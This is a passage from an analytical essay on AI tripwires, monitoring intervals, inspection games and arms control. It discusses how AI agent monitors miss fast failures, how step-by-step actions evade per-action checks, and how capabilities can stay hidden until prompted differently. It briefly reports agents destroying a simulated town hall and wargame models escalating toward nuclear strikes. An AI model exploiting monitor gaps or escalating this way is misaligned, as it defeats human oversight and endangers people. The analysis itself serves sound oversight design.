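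*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through an example about weapons of mass destruction. A model crosses the threshold if it can advise someone without relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. Its developer may then release it only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. Nobody can safely test for this ability directly, so testers set easier tasks and treat failure as a sign that the model is far from the threshold. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests show the capability is near. The same reasoning applies to responding to 14 border encounters instead of 20. Later that year Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, outlined six candidate thresholds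 in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*.

The promised response has followed in at least one prominent case. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the policy's threshold for help with such weapons, so it released the model with the stricter protections the policy required. But according to the policy's list of versions, Anthropic had amended it on May 14, eight days before the release. The amendment made the security standard for those protections somewhat easier to meet, because it no longer required them to stop theft by some sophisticated insiders.

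In another case, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, without the safeguards its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the text was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. An outsider can't settle this by testing the model, because the disagreement is about what the framework required.

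Anthropic has withdrawn its most demanding promise. Its original policy implied that it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic replaced that policy on February 24, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company told Business Insider that it was dropping the commitment because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is organized around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, keeps the same main headings.

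Critics disagreed about how bad this was. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments, but prefers that it do so openly rather than break them silently. GovAI also prefers honesty to promises a company won't keep, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the original policy read as an unconditional promise, and that a company that meant "only if our competitors do the same" could have said so. Karnofsky had recommended such an escape clause in 2024, in case a developer outside the system was close to building a more capable model.

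The commitments may have been useful even so. Karnofsky explains in the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic had earlier reported that its security and other safety teams had to hire much faster to be ready for the stricter level. A tripwire can therefore lead developers to prepare before anything crosses it. Anthropic added safeguards when it could still sell its model, but it withdrew its promise to stop even if competitors went on. Governments would be similarly tempted to withdraw a rule that held back their own forces.

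### How tripwires fail

An opponent can advance in steps that each stay below the threshold. Schelling compared this to a child who has been told not to go into the water, and who begins by sitting on the bank with both feet in it. Even the stock market rules have this gap, because the exchanges measure each fall from the previous day's close. If the S&P 500 fell by 6% a day for five days, no market-wide halt would trigger, and the loss would be:

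*1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 27%*

A second threshold, measured from a fixed starting point, would catch gradual change. For a border, that might mean comparing today's deployments with last January's as well as yesterday's. Karnofsky concedes that if–then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

Repeated false alarms make a tripwire less effective. Most alarms about rare events are false because the events themselves are so uncommon, and if a hold proves unnecessary forty-nine times in fifty, the headquarters will start looking for ways around it. The remedy is to keep the automatic response minimally disruptive and reserve more disruptive responses for alarms that survive a check.

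People can also game a threshold. Staff in a hurry may describe an AI-drafted report as their own work, or divide an operation into parts that are each too small to trigger the threshold. A model may seem to lack a capability until someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools, and a company that wants to release the model has little reason to look hard for it. An adversary who knows the rule can exploit it, for instance by planting doubtful reports to keep forces waiting. Keeping the rule secret would make that harder, but a secret rule can't reassure the other side, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone follows it.

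Preventing people from rewriting a tripwire under pressure is harder, because whoever can make a rule can usually change it. A government could require that any relaxation wait 30 days, by which time most crises would be over, and have the approval of someone outside the chain of command. The delay would also keep a bad rule in place for a month. It therefore suits rules that require a hold or a check, where a mistake wastes hours, but would be reckless for a rule that requires launching anything.

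Sometimes people get used to what lies beyond a threshold, even though nobody has changed it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, describes commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if AI showed deceptive behavior, and argues that models have now met or nearly met such conditions. It calls for companies to pause as if they had made those commitments. That goes too far as a general rule, since anyone can invent a past promise to suit a present opinion, and a threshold chosen in 2020 may have been too low. But the post does give a good reason to write thresholds down with a date, so that anyone who later changes their mind has to say so.

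Tripwires fail most dangerously when the response itself escalates the crisis. Suppose one state sends 12 warships to sea whenever its rival has 10 there, and the rival has the same rule. If one holds an exercise with 10 ships, the other sends 12, which meets the first state's threshold, so it sends 12 too. Both navies are then at sea, although neither government planned a confrontation. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project if it nears some threshold have the same defect. Before adopting a tripwire, planners should ask how the response would look to the rival and whether it would set off any of the rival's own tripwires.

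### A dangerous path made of acceptable steps

A deeper objection is that a tripwire covers only dangers that somebody foresaw. Peiris (2026), in *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that safety rules for AI models cover only whether each action is acceptable by itself, and nobody checks where the actions are heading. When an AI agent works for hours, each output shapes the next, so a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result.

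Peiris, a Cambridge astrophysicist, considers whether monitoring the whole sequence of actions would solve the problem. Engineers do this for robots and self-driving vehicles, whose possible actions are limited and known. Existing methods for AI agents also depend on listing in advance the ways things can go wrong and watching for drift towards them, but an agent can take a route that nobody listed. With only 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a real agent has far more options.

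The argument is stronger than the examples given for it. Peiris cites Payne's nuclear tournament and writes that no single move in it was concerning. But a nuclear strike is concerning by itself, and a rule against first use would have caught it without any knowledge of the earlier turns. Peiris also describes an experiment in which two AI agents ran a virtual city for two weeks and burned down its town hall, which was again a single act that their instructions forbade. A better example from Payne's games is when GPT-5.2 moved tactical nuclear weapons forward, which was often a false alarm but once came shortly before a nuclear strike.

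These cases point to the best reply, which is that a state can limit irreversible acts without predicting what might lead to them. It can require a person's approval before its AI systems fire on foreign forces, enter foreign networks or issue public threats. The rule applies even if nobody can imagine why a system would attempt one of these acts. The list is short because there are far fewer such acts than ways they could come about.

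The reply is strong for physical acts and weaker for political ones. Whether a step can be undone depends partly on how the other side reads it, so no list of irreversible steps will be complete. A series of reversible steps can also leave the person who must approve an irreversible one with no good options. Suppose software has spent a week recommending deployments that are each easy to cancel, and the rival has responded to every one. The officer who must then approve or refuse a strike may believe that refusing means losing the fleet. The officer still has full authority but needed it several days earlier, while the deployments were under way.

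A limit on accumulated change would help with this, and it needs no map either. After a set number of moves visible to the other side, say five, someone who approved none of them would read the whole sequence from the beginning and decide whether to allow a sixth. Five is a guess, and a fast system might make all five moves in a minute, in which case the forces would have to wait for the reader to finish.

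## How often to check

A tripwire is useful only if somebody checks what it measures soon enough to respond. The monitoring interval, the time between checks for signs of escalation, therefore matters as much as the threshold. A headquarters that counts border encounters once a week can learn of a crisis six days late, even if its threshold is perfect.

### The basic rule

Let D be the time from the first visible sign to the point of no return, and R the time a response needs to take effect. The response has to start within D − R hours of the sign, or the warning margin will be negative. A sign that appears just after one check stays unseen until the next, so even checks that never miss anything must satisfy:

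*monitoring interval ≤ D − R*

If D is shorter than R, no schedule helps. A government in that position has to respond faster, find an earlier sign or slow the crisis down.

In the invented crisis, the point of no return came 12 hours after the first sign and the response took 4 hours, which leaves 8 hours for noticing. One perfect check every 8 hours would do. But real checks miss things, so suppose that staff check every 2 hours and have a 50% chance of noticing the sign each time. Four checks fall within the 8 hours, and if they are independent:

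*chance of noticing in time = 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%*

In the faster version, AI cuts D to 5 hours and leaves only 1 hour for noticing. A check every 2 hours has an even chance of falling within that hour, and then an even chance of success:

*0.5 × 0.5 = 25%*

The staff would need to check every 15 minutes to get back to 94%. That is eight times as often for a crisis that moves only 2.4 times as fast, because the response still takes 4 of the 5 hours. Shortening the response may be easier. If it took 1 hour instead of 4, the staff would catch 75% of cases on the original schedule.

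The 94% figure also depends on the checks being independent, which they often aren't. If a faulty filter hides the sign in half of all crises, every check in those crises misses it, so four checks catch no more crises than one. Using a different person or data source may then help more than checking the same screen again.

### What checking costs

Engineers face a similar problem with machines whose failures stay hidden until someone checks. Kamins (1960), in *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, calculated how often to test strategic and defense systems to get the most readiness for the money.

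The simplest version balances two costs. Let c be the cost of a check, λ (lambda) the rate at which trouble starts, k the loss for each hour it goes undetected, and T the interval. Trouble can start at any moment between two checks, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval, an approximation that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also uses. If trouble is rare, the average cost per hour is about:

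*c/T + λkT/2*

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λk/2, equals zero:

*best interval = √(2c/(λk))*

If a check takes one hour of staff time, trouble starts once in 1,000 hours, and each undetected hour does as much harm as losing 20 hours of staff time, the best interval between checks is √(2 ÷ 0.02) = 10 hours. In a tense period when trouble starts once in 100 hours, the best interval falls to about 3 hours, so a tenfold increase in danger requires only about three times as many checks. Software that cut the staff time per check to a tenth would shorten the interval by the same amount.

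Nobody knows λ precisely for an international crisis, but an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two, which raises the total cost by only 25%. The schedule can also change as the danger changes. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats the frequency of checks as a quantity that varies continuously over time.

A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes harm builds up steadily, whereas a crisis has a point of no return. In the example, the 10-hour interval is longer than the 8 hours that D − R allows. Staff should use whichever interval is shorter.

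### An opponent who can time an act

An opponent, unlike a failing machine, can choose when to act. Indian engineers preparing for the country's 1998 nuclear tests timed their work around the passes of American spy satellites, and the explosions surprised the US government.

The mathematics for this situation began with the inspection of machines. In 1961 Cyrus Derman studied "minimax surveillance schedules", which make the worst case as mild as possible, for equipment whose pattern of failure is unknown. Roeloffs (1963), in *Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information*, studied the case in which the owner knows part of the pattern. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) explains that Diamond then replaced Derman's failing machine with a person who deliberately picks the worst moment. Diamond's solution, in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*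 (1982), was to inspect at random times.

The simplest case is a plant that inspectors visit at the end of every year and once during the year. The operator wants to cheat for as long as possible before a visit reveals it. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, shows that no fixed date for the earlier visit is stable. An operator who knows the date starts cheating just after it, so the inspectors would want to come a little later, and the operator would then wait a little longer. If the operator knows the date, the best choice for the inspectors is the middle of the year, which still allows six months of cheating.

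Inspectors can do better by choosing the date at random, with odds that leave the operator nothing to gain from waiting. Measure time as a fraction of the year, and let the operator consider putting off the start from time s by a tiny amount, ds. Waiting gives up ds of undetected time. But if the visit happens during the wait, the operator can then cheat for the rest of the year, 1 − s. The gain and the loss cancel if the chance of a visit during the wait is:

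*ds/(1 − s)*

These chances add up to 1 when s reaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the inspectors never make the extra visit after about August 19. Whenever the operator starts cheating before then, the cheating lasts an average of 1/e of the year, or about 4.4 months. An operator who starts later has less than that before the year-end visit.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, give results for more visits, which the table converts into months:

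| Extra visits a year | Longest undetected time with known, evenly spaced dates | Average undetected time with the best random dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.6 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 1.8 months |
| 10 | 1.1 months | 0.6 months |

When there are many visits, keeping the dates secret helps about as much as doubling the number of visits. Inspectors can publish the probabilities they use to pick the dates without losing this benefit, as long as they keep the dates themselves secret.

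Earlier detection also makes cheating less attractive. If the operator gains the same amount from each month of undetected cheating, a penalty equal to five months of gains would deter it when the one yearly visit comes at a random time, but not when the date is known.

Imperfect checks reduce the benefit of randomness. If a visit reveals only half of all violations, a violation goes undetected for an average of 7.3 months with the best random date and 8 months with the best date known in advance. In Rothenstein and Zamir's version of the game, the operator notices an inspection only if it raises an alarm. After a false alarm, the operator therefore knows that the year's only extra visit is over and can cheat safely until December.

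Avenhaus and Krieger find that evenly spaced visits are best if the operator can see every visit, because any longer gap would give the operator a better opportunity to cheat. So whether to randomize depends on what the opponent can observe. A rival can work out a satellite's orbit but will rarely know when an analyst reads a log.

These games also measure the average time to detection, whereas a government in a crisis needs to detect the sign before a deadline. If it can check every D − R hours, it should keep to that schedule and add random checks. Random timing is most useful when the government can't check that often. Suppose the staff have 8 hours to notice the sign but can manage only two perfect checks a day, 12 hours apart. An opponent who knows the times can start just after a check and always succeed. If the staff choose the time of the first check at random and keep it secret,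 they will catch the opponent 8 times in 12.

### Watching continuously

Software can check every reading as it arrives, leaving almost no gap between checks. The remaining problem is how much evidence to collect before raising an alarm, since a single odd reading is often due to chance.

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a solution in 1954, the cumulative-sum test. It keeps a running total of how far the readings exceed a normal allowance, and never lets the total fall below zero:

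*new total = max(0, old total + reading − allowance)*

An alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. Here is how it would work for armed encounters on a border, with an allowance of 3 a day and a threshold of 6:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The alarm sounds on day 7, although no single day stood out. A tripwire set at 8 encounters in one day would have missed the change. Because the total cannot go below zero, a long quiet period doesn't offset a later increase.

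Raising the threshold prevents false alarms but delays real ones. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that no method can avoid this trade-off. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable worst-case delay grows with the logarithm of the time between them:

*delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ information per reading*

Both times are counted in readings, and the information per reading measures how different the readings look after the change. Lorden also showed that Page's test comes close to this limit. If the readings follow a bell curve and the change shifts them by one standard deviation, the information per reading is 0.5. Making false alarms ten times rarer then adds about 4.6 readings (ln 10 ÷ 0.5) to the delay.

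With hourly readings, that delay would take up more than half of the 8 hours available in the slower crisis and far exceed the single hour available in the faster one. Reducing false alarms was the best way to make a warning credible, but in a fast crisis leaders may not have time to wait. A clearer sign would help with both problems. If the change shifted the readings by two standard deviations, the same improvement would delay the warning by only about 1.2 readings.

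A monitor's settings can also stop working when the pace of events changes. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, replayed the records of 20 AI coding sessions through a monitor whose level rose with signs of trouble and decayed with a half-life of 150 seconds. With one second between actions, the monitor raised an almost constant alarm in all 20 sessions. With one minute between actions, it reached the alarm level in one session, and with two and a half minutes, in none. A cumulative-sum test on the errors in the same sessions gave identical alarms at every pace because it counts actions instead of seconds.

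This makes the cumulative-sum test steadier but not necessarily correct. None of the triggers Modgil tested matched the moments when human reviewers would have stepped in. The result is still a useful caution for crisis monitoring, because a headquarters that tunes its software in a quiet month may find that the alarm never stops once automated forces start reacting to one another.

### How nuclear inspectors set their intervals

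The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, bases its inspection schedule on how much material a weapon would take and how quickly a state could turn that material into one.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's 2022 glossary sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched material. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming that it had already built and tested everything else. The table compares the 2022 conversion times with the timeliness goals in the glossary's 2001 edition, which set how soon inspectors should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity:

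| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Their unirradiated compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. That isn't strict enough under the basic rule, because it sets the interval at about D instead of D − R and so leaves no time for a response. Plutonium metal is the worst case, because a state that removed it just after a monthly inspection could finish the weapon parts almost three weeks before the next inspection.

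The situation is somewhat better in practice. Conversion times don't include the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon, and few states have everything else they would need ready. The IAEA also uses cameras and seals between visits, although a recording gives no warning until someone reviews it.

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, such as the removal of a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which a state takes a little at a time. Interim inspections can reveal abrupt diversion. To look for protracted diversion, inspectors compare what should be in a plant with what is there. Page's test suits that comparison because small losses add up in its running total.

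The interval also depends on the state. Longer detection times may be acceptable where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency reached its broadest positive conclusion, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 of those 190 states. The cost formula supports checking these 75 less often, because a lower λ justifies a longer interval. The risk is that a state wanting to cheat would have a good reason to earn the agency's trust first.

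### How often developers test their models

AI developers have set intervals for testing whether their models have dangerous abilities. Some depend on the calendar and others on effective compute, a measure of the computing power used in training that also accounts for better algorithms. Anthropic's original September 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. In October 2024 the company lengthened the calendar interval to six months. OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2026 policy calls for a risk report every three to six months.

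Under a compute rule, the time between tests depends on the pace of progress. If a developer's effective compute grew tenfold a year, a doubling would take 3.6 months, a fourfold increase 7.2 months and a sixfold increase 9.3 months. If it grew a hundredfold a year, these times would halve. A compute rule therefore requires more frequent tests when progress speeds up, unlike a calendar rule. But a calendar rule also requires new tests of a model that has not changed, which is useful because people keep finding better tools and prompts for it.

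With tests every six months, a dangerous ability can go unnoticed for almost six months, and for three on average. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on D − R. If tests can detect an ability six months before it becomes dangerous (D), and safeguards take four months to build (R), the developer has to test every two months. Testing every six months would catch the ability in time in only one case in three. Starting work on the safeguards before a test shows they are needed would help more than frequent testing, because it shortens R.

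Even a perfect schedule of this kind would show only what a model can do, but a duty officer in a crisis needs to know what an agent is doing at that moment.

### Monitors that watch agents at work

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a way to watch every step of an agent's work without having a second model read it all. A cheap statistical monitor scores each step and calls a language model as a judge only when something looks suspicious. In a simulation that assumed the judge would recognize 90% of failures, this method made 82% of the detections that the judge would make by reading every step, with about 8% of the calls. Dubey then measured a real judge, which recognized only 55% of failures. With the measured figures, the method's share of detections fell from 82% to 43%. It still saved calls, but a government relying on the assumed figure would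 have expected almost twice as many detections as it got.

Timing was a bigger problem. Dubey also ran the monitor on 771 failed tasks from a collection that other researchers assembled. The monitor caught none of the 61% that ended within three steps of the first error. It caught about half of those that lasted at least nine steps after the error, but these were only 7% of the tasks. Faster software would barely help, because the monitor already takes less than a millisecond per step. It has to wait for evidence to build up, as we would expect from Lorden's result.

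A check against a fixed rule can be much quicker. One of Dubey's checks compares each tool result with the forms that the tool can return. It flagged 218 failures, 215 of them within one step of the first error. But it caught fewer than half of the corrupted results and missed most other kinds of failure completely, so it can only supplement the slower monitor.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, similarly found that the signal of a coming violation appeared just before the act and was weak earlier. Software might be able to block an act on such short notice, but a person could not. The agents that Modgil timed typically took about 1.5 seconds between actions, so three steps would last less than five seconds. With so little warning, an officer can intervene only if the agent has to stop and wait for approval, so a compulsory pause before irreversible acts is more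 useful than more frequent checks.

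## Arms control and ways of gaining time in a crisis

If a warning about an AI agent comes only seconds before the agent acts, checking more often helps little, and governments do better to give themselves more time. They can do some of this alone, but they often need a rival's cooperation. Much of arms control theory is about time, although people usually think of arms control as a way to reduce weapons. The theory covers how quickly a state has to act in a crisis and how much notice others would get if it violated an agreement.

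### Forces that can wait

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in making a first strike less rewarding, which would ease the pressure to pre-empt. He wanted forces "peculiarly good at waiting out crises" and at surviving a surprise attack, so that neither side would have to respond quickly to a warning. He and Morton Halperin developed the idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961).

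By this standard, more weapons can sometimes be safer, for example if they are on hidden submarines. Schelling also thought rivals could reach many limits without a treaty, if each held back for as long as the other did. Such limits have to be simple. Two governments can recognize a ban on all nuclear tests, but they are unlikely to settle on the same size limit for explosions without negotiating.

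Gaining time works best if neither side wants a war. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, points out that threats and insecurity may have led to war in 1914, but conciliation led to war in 1939. More time would not have changed Hitler's aims. But if a crisis starts with a false AI-written report, both governments may well want to avoid fighting, and they need time to do so.

### Breakout time

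Negotiators use breakout time to measure how much warning a limit gives. For uranium enrichment, this is roughly the enrichment work still to be done divided by the rate at which the state's centrifuges can do it. An agreement can lengthen breakout time by limiting either the stockpile of enriched uranium or the centrifuges.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited both. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. The uranium estimates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), and the estimates for a complete bomb come from Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

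| When | What Iran would produce | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Under the 2015 deal | Enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | At least 1 year |
| March 2022 | The same | As little as 1 week |
| May 2025 | The same | Probably less than 1 week |
| Before the June 2025 strikes | A complete bomb | 3–6 months |
| After those strikes | A complete bomb | 9–12 months |

Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the issue in the Obama White House, later wrote that the goal of a one-year breakout time was meant to leave time for an international response. If governments needed nine months to organize one, inspectors would have had three months to notice a violation. When breakout time fell below a week, governments could not have organized a response before Iran had the uranium.

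Iran would still have needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, inspectors visited the enrichment plants often enough to notice a rapid attempt to produce weapons-grade uranium, but Iran would probably have built the weapon at secret sites. Outsiders' last good chance to intervene would therefore have come while they still knew where the uranium was, well before the bomb was finished.

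The one-year breakout figure also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government had long thought that it was more likely to use secret ones. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the figure had been helpful in "selling it politically". That may explain why the figure received more attention than it deserved as a measure of what Iran could do.

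Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025. The estimated time Iran would need to build a complete bomb rose by about six months, but outsiders could see much less of its nuclear program. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that, as of November 13, 2026, inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites, and the IAEA did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, which Iran had declared the day before the bombing began. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

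By then the gap in inspections had lasted 17 months, longer than the 9 to 12 months Iran was thought to need for a bomb. This doesn't mean Iran was building one. The US director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and intelligence services have sources besides inspectors. But a longer breakout time gives less warning if nobody can tell when a country has started working towards a bomb.

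### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the government's arms control agency, thought the arms control debate paid too much attention to catching violations. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it also fears the consequences. He made the same case in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

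Iklé distinguished between restoring the military balance that would have existed without an agreement and going further to punish the violator. Restoring the balance alone is a weak deterrent, because a cheater gains if undetected and is no worse off if caught. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

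A little algebra shows how much depends on the response. Let G be the gain from successful cheating, p the chance of detection, r the chance that detection leads to an effective response, and P the penalty on top of losing the gain. The cheater can expect:

*(1 − pr)G − prP*

If P is zero, the expected value of cheating is never negative, so cheating is always worth a try. With a 90% chance of detection and a certain response, a penalty of about a ninth of the gain is enough to deter cheating. If the chance of detection stays at 90% but only one detection in three leads to a response, the penalty has to exceed 2.3 times the gain. Perfect inspections would lower that only to twice the gain, while doubling the chance of a response would lower it to about two-thirds of the gain.

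Governments often respond slowly to treaty violations. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. Leaving allowed it to build similar missiles, the restorative response that Iklé thought inadequate. Roberts adds that states seldom help to enforce a treaty when the violation does not threaten them. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries showed little in Iraq's.

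Iklé's argument is even more relevant to AI, because a violation might show up only in computer logs that most governments couldn't interpret. A state accused of training a forbidden model could plausibly call the evidence a misunderstanding, and its accusers might spend the whole warning period arguing about it.

### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Moscow and Washington could take up to 12 hours to arrive, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and had to guess what Moscow wanted. According to Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, the United States responded by proposing a direct link in December 1962, the two sides signed an agreement in June 1963, and a teletype line opened that August.

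The hotline removed the delay in sending messages, but leaders still decided what to say and when to use it. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 20 messages over it. Johnson assured Moscow that Washington was trying to restrain Israel. When Kosygin threatened military action, Johnson responded by moving a fleet towards Syria. Neither side had used the line in the tense weeks before the war, when there was more time to prevent it.

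A hotline also depends on a prompt answer. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) describes a 2008 agreement between the American and Chinese militaries that allows 48 hours or more to reply to a request for a call. In the invented crisis with a point of no return at hour 12, a reply could come a day and a half too late and still comply with the agreement.

In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. A former Pentagon adviser recalled that when the Americans called, "It just rang", and the two sides did not speak until about 24 hours later. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese staff did answer test calls and holiday greetings.

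Chinese leaders are reluctant to use hotlines because they prefer to consult one another before an officer speaks, and because they suspect that Americans use the calls to avoid the consequences of trouble the Americans themselves caused. The two sides also disagree about who should speak to whom. The San Juan Daily Star reports that when American officials complained in 2021 about three unanswered attempts to reach China's top military officer, a state-run Chinese newspaper replied that Beijing had offered a conversation with its defense minister instead.

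Senior US and Chinese officers resumed calls after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. A scheduled call in a calm month is weak evidence that anyone will answer in an emergency. An unannounced call at night that requires a decision from someone senior would be a better test.

AI makes a trusted line between rival leaders more valuable. Shanahan warns that adversaries could fabricate audio or video of leaders talking about a crisis. Leaders could use an authenticated line to disown a fake within minutes. It would be harder to convince a rival that a drone had attacked because of a software error, since a government that meant to attack might make the same claim.

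### Notice, alert levels and incidents

A state can also prevent some alarms by announcing its activities. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to use the hotline to give notice of activities the other side might misunderstand, such as missile launches, and in 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Such notice helps only if it reaches the radar crews, and Norway's notice in 1995 did not reach them.

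A 1986 agreement among European and North American states required 42 days' notice of military exercises involving 13,000 troops or more. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their exercise in September 2017, a figure Western governments thought far too low. In February 2022, Russia moved troops into Belarus for another announced exercise and then used them to invade Ukraine. Notice of an exercise makes honest behavior easier to recognize, but it can also provide cover for an attack.

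Lower alert levels give leaders more time by making forces slower to use. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. This was close to the reciprocal restraint Schelling had imagined. A bomber without weapons on board can't take off to attack during a six-minute false alarm, though nobody can prove that these steps prevented a war.

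In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other. Crews could restore the targets within minutes and neither side could check whether the other had complied, so the agreement added almost no time in a crisis.

The main objection to lower alert levels is that a rival may rearm first. If one side can rearm its bombers in 2 hours and the other needs 24, the slower side is exposed for 22 hours and has a reason to start rearming at the first sign of trouble. Lower alert levels are safest when rearming is visible and takes both sides about equally long, and when each has other forces, such as submarines, that can survive an attack in the meantime.

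Negotiations have the same weakness. Israel attacked Iran two days before a planned round of American-Iranian talks, and Iran's president later asked how his country could be sure this would not happen again. People who distrusted Iran had feared it would use the talks to advance its program. A pause is easier to accept when neither side would lose much if the other abused it.

Incident agreements set rules for forces that operate close together. After several collisions, the American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and to meet every year to discuss incidents. Naval officers generally considered the agreement a success, and the meetings continued even when relations between the two countries were bad. But the agreement could not stop deliberate acts, such as when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

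### What inspectors can see of AI

Nuclear inspectors can often settle a question with a physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can partly explain what happens inside a model, but not well enough for experts on both sides to agree on what the model might do.

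An inspector can count drones, but a drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, could show that the software is the version its owner declared. But the owner could install another version minutes after the inspector leaves, so the breakout time for a limit on the drone's software is close to zero.

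Conduct is easier to observe than code. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modeled partly on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. A rule that uncrewed boats must keep a certain distance from foreign warships works without access to the boats' code, because both navies can measure the distance. But they can detect a violation only when it happens.

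Proposals to limit the training of powerful models rely on the chips, which are physical and easier to count than software. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check the records against the developer's account of its training runs. Suppose that a forbidden run uses 2% of a country's registered chips and leaves a record on each. The chance that a sample of 114 chips includes at least one of them is:

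*1 − 0.98¹¹⁴ ≈ 90%*

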